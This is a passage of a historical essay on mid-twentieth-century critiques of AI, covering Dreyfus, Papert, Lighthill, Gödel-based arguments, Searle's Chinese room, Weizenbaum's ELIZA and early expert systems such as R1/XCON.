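- Psychological: the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
- Epistemological: formal rules can capture everything people know how to do, whether or not people follow such rules themselves.
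- Ontological: the world consists of separate facts that mean the same in any context.

An engineer does not need the biological and psychological assumptions. A program might reproduce what people do by entirely different means, just as an astronomer's equations predict a planet's path although the planet does no calculation. Dreyfus's case against AI, unlike his case against a theory of psychology, therefore rested on the epistemological and ontological assumptions.

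### Papert's reply

The longest answer came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, is often abusive, but he was careful about what he was attacking. He did not mind whether Dreyfus thought machines would play chess. He minded that people praised the paper because they liked its conclusions. He found three separate claims in it:

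- There is a limit in principle to what digital computers can do.
- AI research has stagnated.
- The limit is not far beyond what programs have already achieved.

Papert answered Dreyfus's claim of a limit in principle by asking what standard of intelligence it assumed. A machine that ignored the jockey's quarrel would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so would most intelligent people. If intelligence requires never overlooking anything that matters, neither digital machines nor people are intelligent, and the argument does not show that machines lack ordinary human ability. Papert added that a limit would not matter to researchers unless a critic could say where it was.

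Papert thought the stagnation Dreyfus saw was an illusion that came from relying on old sources. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of the earliest work. Papert also argued that a maturing field looks stagnant from outside because its researchers stop building whole demonstrations and study technical problems. A metallurgist, for example, may do more for aviation than an early inventor did without being able to build an aeroplane. Dreyfus had mocked an MIT robot for needing minutes to pick up a block. Papert replied that the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made programs easier to change, and that they had cut the time by a factor of ten while the article was in press.

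His most important objection was that Dreyfus, in claiming that the limit was near, repeatedly took the failure of one algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, as proof that no algorithm could do the job. For instance, Dreyfus argued that a computer could not use a huge store of facts because searching it would take too long. Reading the list from the beginning would take too long, but people find a name in a telephone directory without reading every page because the names are in alphabetical order, and programmers had much better methods than that. To show that a task is impossible for computers, a critic has to rule out every procedure, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

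Dreyfus also ignored the size of the machines. Even if a task was beyond the computers of 1960, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage it. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no place for any number between "twenty" and "enormous". The "twenty" came from Dreyfus's claim that a checkers program can explore every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead, which he used to explain why checkers was programmable and chess was not. Even with five choices a turn, that is about 95 trillion sequences, and Papert estimated that a computer analysing each in a few microseconds would take centuries to play a game.

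Papert also corrected the belief, held by Dreyfus and many others, that Gelernter's geometry program had discovered the proof about isosceles triangles. People had found the proof before any program existed, by working by hand through rules that Marvin Minsky proposed in 1956. Gelernter's program later proved harder theorems.

Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess. In 1967, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with no comment except his sentence about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

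That defence is partly fair, because beating one weak player proves little about chess, let alone language. But the game created a problem for Dreyfus. If Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, he had just misjudged chess and might misjudge other areas in the same way. If it was insignificant because it was no world champion, then the limit he said was near lay beyond most people's ability, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence were not deluded.

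Papert had shown that Dreyfus's conclusion did not follow from his evidence, but not that programs would succeed, and some of his own expectations were wrong. He thought intelligence came from a great deal of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, so the main obstacles were a lack of money and talented people. He considered it perverse to draw profound conclusions from the experiments Dreyfus discussed, which had taken less programming than a new computer language. He also dismissed as romantics those who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Neural networks, which begin training with random weights, are much closer to those machines than to the large, carefully designed systems Papert recommended.

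### The critique after neural networks

Much of what Dreyfus wrote was about programs of the 1960s, and he often described them correctly. Their designers did select the essential features in advance, and the programs did fail when a problem was not already divided into neat pieces. Researchers who tried to write down everyday knowledge as rules struggled for decades.

But Dreyfus also claimed that significant progress with language and complex patterns was beyond all digital computers and would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort". This was false. Neural networks now recognise faces, translate and answer riddles, and they run on ordinary digital computers. Each weight in a network is a number with a fixed count of digits, and each step in its operation is exact arithmetic.

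Dreyfus granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but he set this aside because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. He did not consider that a network much simpler than a brain might learn the same abilities from examples, without anyone knowing the brain's equations or the rules of the task.

The epistemological assumption contains two claims. The first is that people can state rules for everyday skills in terms of the things those skills involve, such as boxes, pens and jockeys. Dreyfus denied this, and the success of neural networks is evidence that he was right, since engineers made progress after they stopped trying to write such rules. The second is that a machine following formal rules of some kind can perform these skills. Dreyfus also denied this, but he was wrong.

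In 1968 Papert imagined a sealed computer sorting cubes into two stacks. Observers trying to work out its sorting rule might find only rough descriptions, never an exact one, because the program consists of elementary instructions and contains no sentence about edges or corners. They might wrongly conclude that no computer could simulate the behaviour of a computer. People who study large neural networks are in much the same position.

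Much of Dreyfus's psychology can survive the failure of his prediction, as the game of Go shows. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, proposed a few promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search then worked through the consequences. The networks were a fair imitation of what Dreyfus called zeroing in, and the search of what he called counting out. Dreyfus was right that strong play combines the two, but he thought only a person could zero in.

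### The combinatorial explosion

Dreyfus and his opponents both kept meeting the obstacle of combinatorial explosion, the extremely rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Papert took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position, and 7 in checkers. A chess program that looks one move ahead for each player has to consider 30 replies to each of 30 moves, or 900 sequences. Each further turn multiplies the total by 30, so looking ahead n turns means considering 30ⁿ sequences. The table gives the time needed at a million sequences a second, a generous speed for a 1960s computer.

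| Turns ahead, counting both players | Sequences in checkers | Sequences in chess | Time for chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 900 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 2,401 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 5.8 million | 656 billion | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 282 million | 590 trillion | 19 years |

If a program checks every possible move, a computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two turns further in the same time, since two more turns multiply the work by 900. Papert's point about capacity therefore needs a qualification, because more computing power helps a great deal only if the program can avoid most of that work.

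A chess program can shorten its search by keeping only the five most plausible moves in each position. This cuts the sequences for six turns from 729 million to 15,625, but the program may discard the winning move. A safe method, called alpha-beta pruning, skips only what cannot affect the decision, so the program makes the same choice as it would after a full search. For example, if the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that another move lets the opponent take its queen for nothing, it can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. The second move is already worse than the first. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only about 54,000 final positions for six turns.

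The explosion affects more than games. A program that reasons from a thousand facts can combine them in about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. Most combinations are useless, and the program has to find the useful ones without trying them all. The British critic James Lighthill put this difficulty at the centre of his case.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's main AI group was at Edinburgh, under Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes. By the early 1970s it was pressing for an expensive American computer. Brian Flowers chaired the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the work. He wanted an opinion from outside the field and asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. The Council published Lighthill's survey with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

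Lighthill described his survey as a layperson's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in the archives that he charged for 39 days' work and that the Council had given him guidance beforehand. Agar also traces the report's main criticism to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. These findings are a reason to doubt that the report was as independent as the Council suggested, although they do not make its arguments wrong.

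Lighthill divided AI into three categories by purpose. He generally approved of advanced automation, which aimed at useful machines, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system, which aimed at scientific understanding. Both had disappointed people, but they had respectable achievements and clear goals. The third category, which he called building robots, was a "bridge" between the other two. It included programs for playing games, stacking blocks and solving puzzles, and he thought it had largely failed. Without the bridge, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single subject.

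Lighthill's main evidence was that general methods kept failing while specialised ones worked. The DENDRAL program could infer a molecule's structure from mass spectrometer measurements because its developers had put in a great deal of chemistry. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had designed the formula for scoring positions. He thought the machine contributed only speed and reliability.

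Lighthill also considered the strongest evidence against his view, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in English. It carried out commands, answered questions and queried ambiguous instructions. Lighthill admired it, but it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject. Dreyfus had already objected to treating first steps as evidence of later success, and Lighthill added an explanation of why progress would stall.

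Lighthill's forecasts for the next 25 years were better than those of most enthusiasts. He reported a widespread view that the twentieth century would not produce highly general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge, and it did not. He expected AI to split into specialities, each close to its own field of application, which is roughly what happened in many areas. But he called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on cheques. Over a longer period, his preference for specialised systems looks worse, because language models cover far more subjects than DENDRAL did and nobody wrote their knowledge in by hand.

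### The replies and the cuts

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that the middle category should stand for basic research into the general principles of intelligent behaviour in animals or machines. John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, made the same objection in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that Lighthill's scheme had no place for the field's main scientific activity, the study of how to represent information and solve problems. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead without modelling a brain or building a product.

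McCarthy disputed some of the evidence too. Lighthill had pointed out that conventional engineering could land an aircraft automatically, and more reliably than a human pilot. McCarthy answered that the aircraft had radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and that to land on a dirt strip with cows and potholes, it would have to see. He also denied that the combinatorial explosion had surprised researchers. They had known about it from the start, he said, and a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it. He admitted, though, that some people had briefly expected too much of general heuristics for proving theorems.

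McCarthy ended with criticisms about as harsh as Lighthill's. He wrote that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and announced it without explaining how the program worked or what anyone could learn from it. Others, he wrote, invented a general scheme meant to fit any problem and published predictions that depended on it. He judged that AI had been "only moderately successful". He also mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs did not get much better by 1978. The chess master David Levy won that bet by beating the strongest program of the day.

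British researchers were divided over the report. Michie defended the field and asked for more money for computers. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill. So did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had moved to Edinburgh to study the mind. Bushell (2025) recounts in *Brain boxes* that Longuet-Higgins valued AI as a tool for understanding the brain and, in his reply, coined the term "cognitive science" for such work.

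Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly as a result of the report. According to the introduction to the online edition of the *Lighthill Report*, the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to new money under the government's Alvey computing programme. Research continued in the meantime. Some of the damage at Edinburgh had other causes. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who handled much of the department's administration, had left in 1970, and those who stayed were already quarrelling over his duties and access to computers before Lighthill wrote his report.

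### The 1972 survey and the disputed winter

While Lighthill was preparing his report, Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. He published the answers in *Nature* in February 1973. Almost nobody expected it in less than twenty years, and the answers were divided fairly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Michie also asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

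Michie's respondents were much more cautious than the scientists Lighthill had quoted, who had written of an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s and of machines surpassing people by 2000. If Michie's sample was typical, critics who attacked the boldest forecasts were attacking a minority of the field. The respondents who answered twenty years turned out to be wrong. The middle answer implied a date of 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT fell short of an adult in many ways, but 2022 was a far better guess than Simon's or Minsky's.

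Many histories treat the cuts of these years as part of a general "AI winter", a collapse in funding and confidence. Agar notes that writers have long considered Lighthill's criticisms a major cause. In the United States, a 1969 law required military research to have a direct military purpose. This made it harder for the Defense Department's research agency, the main American sponsor of AI, to support open-ended work. In 1976 the agency declined to extend a five-year programme on understanding speech.

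The historian Thomas Haigh rejects this account in his 2023 article *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*. He argues that AI grew as a field during the 1970s, citing the rising membership of the American computing society's special interest group on AI. Researchers also had a new journal and regular international conferences. The phrase "AI winter" dates from the 1980s, when people in the field feared that a commercial boom would collapse. Later writers applied it to the 1970s.

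The two accounts differ partly because one is about funding and the other is about membership. Funding for machine translation in the United States and for basic AI research in Britain did collapse, and those cuts ended or diverted careers. But a field can gain members while some of its largest laboratories lose money. If the number of researchers kept rising through the supposed winter, neither Dreyfus nor Lighthill persuaded the profession as a whole that its methods could not lead to machines with human abilities.

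## Arguments that computers cannot think or should not decide, 1961 to 1994

Bar-Hillel and Lighthill judged machines largely by what programs had achieved, so better programs could weaken their objections. Other critics looked for objections that no improvement in technology could remove. J. R. Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued from a theorem of logic that no computer can match the human mind. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought computers should not make certain decisions even if they could make them correctly.

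### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic. Many mathematicians had hoped to find one that could. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough for a machine to check each step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

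Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then built a formula, usually called G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove this formula". If the system proved G, it could also confirm by arithmetic that a proof of G exists, and so prove the denial of G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G amounts to, G is true.

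Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and follows definite rules. With enough time and paper, someone could write down its initial assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules.
2. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system.
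3. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, that system has a formula G that it cannot prove. The machine cannot produce G as true.
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas pointed out that adding G to the machine's axioms would not help, because the improved machine would have a new formula of the same kind. Programming the machine to keep adding such formulas would not help either, because the rule for adding them would be part of the machine, and a person could apply Gödel's method to the whole. His argument also applied to a machine that chose at random among permitted steps, since this would not let it prove anything the rules did not already allow.

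Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many respects and thought engineers could imitate any particular piece of mental behaviour. He denied only that one machine could imitate all of it. He also accepted that a very complex artefact might one day begin to have a mind of its own, and might even recognise its own formula G as true, but he said it would then no longer be a machine in the sense he meant. Nearly everything in his paper is therefore compatible with engineers building an artificial mind.

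### Turing's answer and the problem of consistency

Turing had answered the objection before Lucas published it. In a lecture in 1947 he said that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent, but that the theorems implied nothing about the intelligence of a machine that was allowed to make mistakes. In 1950 he added that nobody had proved that people were free of the same limits. He also observed that a person could catch out one particular machine, but that there was "no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines".

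Lucas answered Turing's last remark well. Someone who believes that the mind is a machine has to believe that it is one particular machine, so Lucas needed to find fault only with that one, even if another machine could prove the missing formula. But this answer does not address Turing's point about mistakes, which leads to the main weakness in Lucas's argument.

The problem is in step 4. Gödel showed only that G is true if the system is consistent, and as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. This may seem safe to assume for a short list of familiar axioms, but nobody could tell by inspecting the rules of a machine complicated enough to imitate a human brain. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency,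 so if people are such machines, they cannot prove theirs.

Lucas replied that people are fallible, which is different from being inconsistent. In ordinary logic, a system that contains one contradiction can prove any statement. People do not assert just anything, and when they notice a contradiction they withdraw one of the claims behind it. Lucas thought a mind could therefore reasonably affirm its own consistency by informal argument, without a proof inside a formal system.

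People have this goal but sometimes fail to meet it. Lucas himself mentions early set theory, which mathematicians found natural until they discovered a contradiction in it. A machine could also hold its beliefs provisionally and drop those that led to trouble. Lucas insisted that Gödel's theorem would still apply to such a machine, but it does not always. If the machine never signals that a belief is final, the beliefs it never withdraws need not be the theorems of any formal system.

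The philosopher C. H. Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in his own *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). He is also the source of a well-known parody, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Nobody would infer that other people have a mental power that Lucas lacks, because a similar sentence can be written about anyone.

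Gödel concluded more carefully in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He favoured the first possibility but did not claim to have proved it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached a similar position in 1967, suggesting that a person might be a machine without being able to discover which one.

### Penrose's versions

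In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose applied the argument to mathematicians as a community. He asked what would follow if they all judged mathematical truth by the same algorithm. If they can see that the algorithm is valid, they can also see that its formula G is true, although the algorithm cannot establish it. Otherwise, mathematics rests on a procedure that nobody has reason to trust. Penrose thought this absurd, because mathematicians convince one another by breaking a proof into steps that each can see are correct.

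Roger Penrose concluded that mathematical insight is not computation. Because a computer can in principle simulate the known laws of physics to any accuracy, his conclusion also required new physics, which he suggested would come from a future theory joining quantum mechanics to gravity. A defender of the computational view can answer that mathematicians check proofs by public standards, while their brains find and judge ideas in ways they cannot inspect. If the brain's procedure is untidy and sometimes wrong, nothing absurd follows from treating it as a computation.

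Penrose took up this answer in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His conclusion there was that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm, where a sound algorithm is one that yields only truths. He argued at length that an unsound or unknowable algorithm was implausible too. He also gave a new argument that does not require anyone to examine a machine's rules:

1. Suppose that my mathematical reasoning is equivalent to a formal system F.
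2. I know that my reasoning is sound. F is therefore sound, and so is the larger system F′, made by adding to F the supposition that I am F.
3. I can conclude that the Gödel formula of F′ is true.
4. But F′ contains everything I can conclude from the supposition, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel formula. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the fault lies in step 2. He showed that a reasoner who claims to know that all its own reasoning is sound can derive a contradiction from that claim without supposing that it is a machine. The contradiction in step 4 is therefore no reason to reject the supposition in step 1. A mind that ran on Penrose's new physics would have the same difficulty. Neither Lucas nor Penrose showed that people know their own reasoning is sound, as the argument requires, so human insight is a poor basis for contrasting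 people with machines.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He accepted what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, and did not claim that there was anything a computer could not do. His example was Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not, although the story does not say so.

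Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room doing the program's work by hand. People outside pass in a story and questions written in Chinese, and he follows English rules for matching the symbols by shape and passing other symbols back. His answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know that they are answers or that the story is about a hamburger. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concluded that running it cannot be what makes anyone understand Chinese. He wrote that this reasoning did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and applied to any computer simulation of the mind.

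Many readers gave the systems reply, which holds that Searle is only one part of the room and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and stored symbols. In the same way, a brain can understand English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand any Chinese.

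Searle's answer assumes that he must understand anything that a system inside him understands. Defenders of the systems reply deny this, suggesting that the memorised program might produce a second mind, which understands Chinese and shares his brain but not his beliefs. Searle found this incredible, but his sense of what he understands might not reveal everything his brain was producing.

Searle's intuition may also depend on how small the room seems. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one per second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related criticism in 1990. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but would be wrong to conclude that light is not an electromagnetic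 wave, because the frequency of the magnet's waves is far too low to see. Searle replied that physicists can explain how electromagnetic waves produce light, while nobody has explained how symbols alone could acquire a meaning. It is fair to ask supporters of strong AI for such an explanation, but the fact that nobody has given one does not prove that none exists.

According to the robot reply, the room fails because its symbols have no connection with the world. If the computer controlled a robot that could see hamburgers, pick them up and burn them, its symbols might mean something. Searle first answered that this concedes that a program is not enough by itself. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols, and the symbols he sent out would move the robot's arms without his knowing it. But this shows only that the person inside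 does not know what the symbols refer to. Some philosophers think a symbol gets its meaning from its causal links with things outside, even if no part of the system is aware of those links.

Searle considered the brain a machine, and allowed that another kind of machine could think if it had what he called the same causal powers. Fisher and Severini attribute to him roughly the view that only living things can think, which he did not hold. He left it to biology to explain what these causal powers are. He argued that a program that only simulates them would not be enough, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. His opponents answer that simulating some processes actually carries them out. A simulated calculator really adds, and they think understanding may be like addition in this respect.

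Searle designed the room so that nobody outside it can find anything wrong with its answers. This would still hold if the answers were diagnoses, legal opinions or proofs. A machine could therefore outperform people at every task without contradicting Searle. Lucas, by contrast, had to find something that a person could do and the machine could not.

### What Weizenbaum learned from ELIZA

Weizenbaum had seen how readily people credit a machine with understanding. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that held typed conversations in English. The program searched each sentence for keywords, each of which had rules for taking the sentence apart and using the pieces in a reply. It contained no information about hatred, but it could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by finding the pattern "you … me" and putting the word in between into a template.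 When it found no keyword, it typed something neutral such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier topic.

The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who turns patients' statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture on his work, he was also shocked that therapists suggested automating therapy and that some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote in 1966 that a computer system might treat several hundred patients an hour.

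In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in a passage quoted by the journalist Kelli María Korducki, Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". "Delusional" may be too strong, since people can confide in a diary without believing that it listens. But according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, a head of safety at OpenAI had a similar reaction, describing an emotional, personal conversation with ChatGPT soon after the company gave it a voice in 2023. Knowing how such a program works evidently does not prevent the reaction. Users' sense of being understood is therefore weak evidence that a machine understands them, whatever one thinks of the Chinese room argument.

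### Decisions that computers ought not to make

Weizenbaum's main argument in the book was moral. *Judging Computation* quotes a passage in which he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may be correct. He objected that computers would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that the limits on the use of computers are a matter of what people ought to do, which neither mathematics nor engineering can settle.

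Weizenbaum believed that a computer's intelligence would always be alien where certain human affairs were concerned. People learn about fear, shame and loyalty by growing up with human bodies among other people, while a computer acquires its knowledge in some other way. If a program predicted from shopping records which defendants would commit another crime, a defendant could object that nobody should go to prison because of a shopping list, even if the program was usually right. That objection concerns only the evidence, whereas Weizenbaum thought the machine's whole background was wrong for such work.

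He also worried about responsibility. Large programs grow over years as many people change them, until nobody fully understands them. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* gives the example of Deep Blue, where someone may know how the program works in general but not why it made a particular move against Kasparov. That is tolerable in chess, but someone who loses a court case is owed a reason. An official who cannot give one still holds the office but has left the decision to the program.

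Weizenbaum's argument about alien experience is weaker than his argument about reasons. Judges often decide cases about lives very unlike their own, and a shared background can bring prejudice as well as sympathy. Judges also give reasons that may not be the real causes of their decisions. These points weaken the case for leaving such decisions entirely to people, but a defendant or a patient may still be entitled to more than a correct answer.

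### McCarthy's review

McCarthy, who had defended AI against Lighthill, attacked the book in a review called *An Unreasonable Book*. He circulated a draft in March 1976, and Weizenbaum answered it the next month. According to Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, the draft attributed five main points to the book:

- Computers cannot reason as powerfully as people.
- There are tasks that people should not program computers to do.
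- Science has given people a wrong view of life.
- Science is not the main source of knowledge.
- Certain people and institutions are bad.

Weizenbaum accepted only the point about tasks as a fair account of one of the book's main themes. He had written in the book that he saw no way to set an upper limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He said his central claim was that no single way of seeing the world is enough, whether it comes from science, religion, politics or comparing people with computers.

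Much of the quarrel was about motives. McCarthy had linked Weizenbaum's book to the political style of the new left and to struggles over appointments at MIT, and Weizenbaum called such tactics indecent. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy agreed to drop or rewrite these remarks. Weizenbaum had also asked whether McCarthy knew through science that his children were his own, and McCarthy admitted that he had overstated the role of science. He proposed a public debate at MIT.

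McCarthy also disputed the claim that a computer's different experience must keep it from understanding people. He pointed out that many people who are both deaf and blind develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. This is good evidence that understanding does not require the usual senses, but weaker evidence about machines, because a deaf and blind child still has a human body and a family.

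McCarthy asked why it would be immoral even to try to build a psychotherapy program if it had to pass the usual medical tests for benefits and side effects. He thought such work was premature, but disagreed with Weizenbaum that it was "obscene." He wanted a definition of the word that would tell a graduate student which research to avoid, and he feared that vague moral language would help people who wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific work.

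Weizenbaum answered that a treatment can remove symptoms and still do too much harm. He compared computer therapy with lobotomy, and with surgeons who come to see everyone as an object to cut and sew. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would learn to see himself as an object too. McCarthy replied that a treatment that destroys part of the personality is not a cure, so a proper test would count that harm. They were closer on this point than their tone suggests, but they still differed over whether anyone had to run the test before condemning the treatment.

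Other AI researchers were kinder. Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg had worked on DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill praised. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Buchanan thought even readers who already knew about computers could benefit from the challenge to their moral criteria. Lederberg, in a review with the same title, found a mixture of well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading. Ben Kuipers of MIT congratulated McCarthy on his review, but wrote in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) that harsh accusations were obscuring some important concerns. McCarthy and Weizenbaum were still arguing ten years later. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), McCarthy saw no limit to how well machines might eventually understand people, though he thought some of his colleagues overrated the progress so far.

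### How the arguments bear on maximalism

*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if Lucas or Penrose were right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of people, even in principle. The claim of possibility would then be false in its strictest form, and so would the claims about method and timing if they were about a complete match. But Lucas called the question the machine cannot answer "niggling, even trivial". A computer that could do every existing job but could not recognise its own Gödel formula would still transform the economy.

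No success by a machine can refute the logic of Lucas's argument, because any consistent machine that does arithmetic still has a formula it cannot prove. Observing people cannot confirm the argument either, because a person says only a finite number of things in a lifetime, and some program could produce all of them. Penrose's argument is easier to test against evidence, because he thought ordinary mathematical understanding involved noncomputable insight. AI systems' proofs of famous conjectures count against the idea that such discoveries require that insight. Some later critics have used different mathematics to argue that human-like AI is out of reach.

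Even if Searle's argument is correct, all four maximalist claims could still be true. Test scores cannot refute the argument, because Searle assumed that the computer performs perfectly. But anyone who believes both that a task requires real understanding and that computers have none must give up one of those beliefs once a computer performs the task well. The dispute over whether language models understand is often about which belief to give up.

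A country that accepted Weizenbaum's argument would keep human judges and therapists however capable computers became, so computers would have less effect on courts and therapy than maximalists expect. But a moral objection slows adoption only if laws, professions or customers enforce it. His objection already assumed that machine verdicts could be correct, so more accurate ones would not refute it. Experiments could test some of his supporting beliefs, for example by comparing how patients see themselves after treatment by a program or by a person.

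## Expert systems and the study of human know-how, 1980 to 1993

While philosophers argued about whether any program could think, companies began to use expert systems, programs that did part of a specialist's job by applying the specialist's rules of thumb to one narrow kind of problem. Newell and Simon had looked for general ways of reasoning, but by the late 1970s many researchers thought intelligence depended mainly on knowledge, and this view led to expert systems. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

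If Feigenbaum was right, a large enough collection of rules might eventually cover everything people know. Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that much of this knowledge could not be put into rules. In the 1980s his argument gained support from researchers who watched people at work.

### A chain of rules

An expert system keeps its if-then rules separate from its inference engine, the general program that applies them. Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive, and the system has these rules:

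1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no place yet and a cabinet has a suitable free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller is in its slot and the drive has no cable, add a cable to connect them.

At first only the condition of rule 1 is true, so the engine applies that rule and adds a controller. This makes the condition of rule 2 true, and applying rule 2 then makes the condition of rule 3 true. The engine stops when no rule applies. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, worked in the other direction. It started with a possible diagnosis, found the rules that could support it and asked the doctor for the facts those rules required.

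A programmer can add a fourth rule without rewriting the other three, and the system can print the chain to explain its result. But it will add a controller even if the customer has a spare one at home, unless someone has thought of that case.

### R1 at Digital Equipment

The most famous commercial expert system was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose among about 400 components for its VAX computers, so most orders were unique. Employees had to check each order for missing parts and work out how everything fitted together. DEC had tried to automate the task with ordinary programs and failed.

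In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott describes a prototype with 250 rules that could handle simple orders by April 1979. He guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. Six experts then checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in fine details that the human staff didn't usually work out.

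Regular use went less smoothly. In the last eight months of 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although some of the reports were mistaken. One complaint, that R1's diagrams were useless for incomplete orders, shocked McDermott. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the factory would assemble what it could while someone asked the customer about the rest. R1 instead added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. The developers had learned the rules for fitting computers together but not how the factory used those rules.

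By the time of Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside DEC, the program had grown to 2,500 rules. Maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. Estimates of the savings differ. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported $25 million a year, while Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million with XCON and a related system. DEC sold computers to AI laboratories, so it had a reason to advertise the savings, but even the lower figure would easily have paid for the 59 technical staff who maintained its expert systems by 1989.

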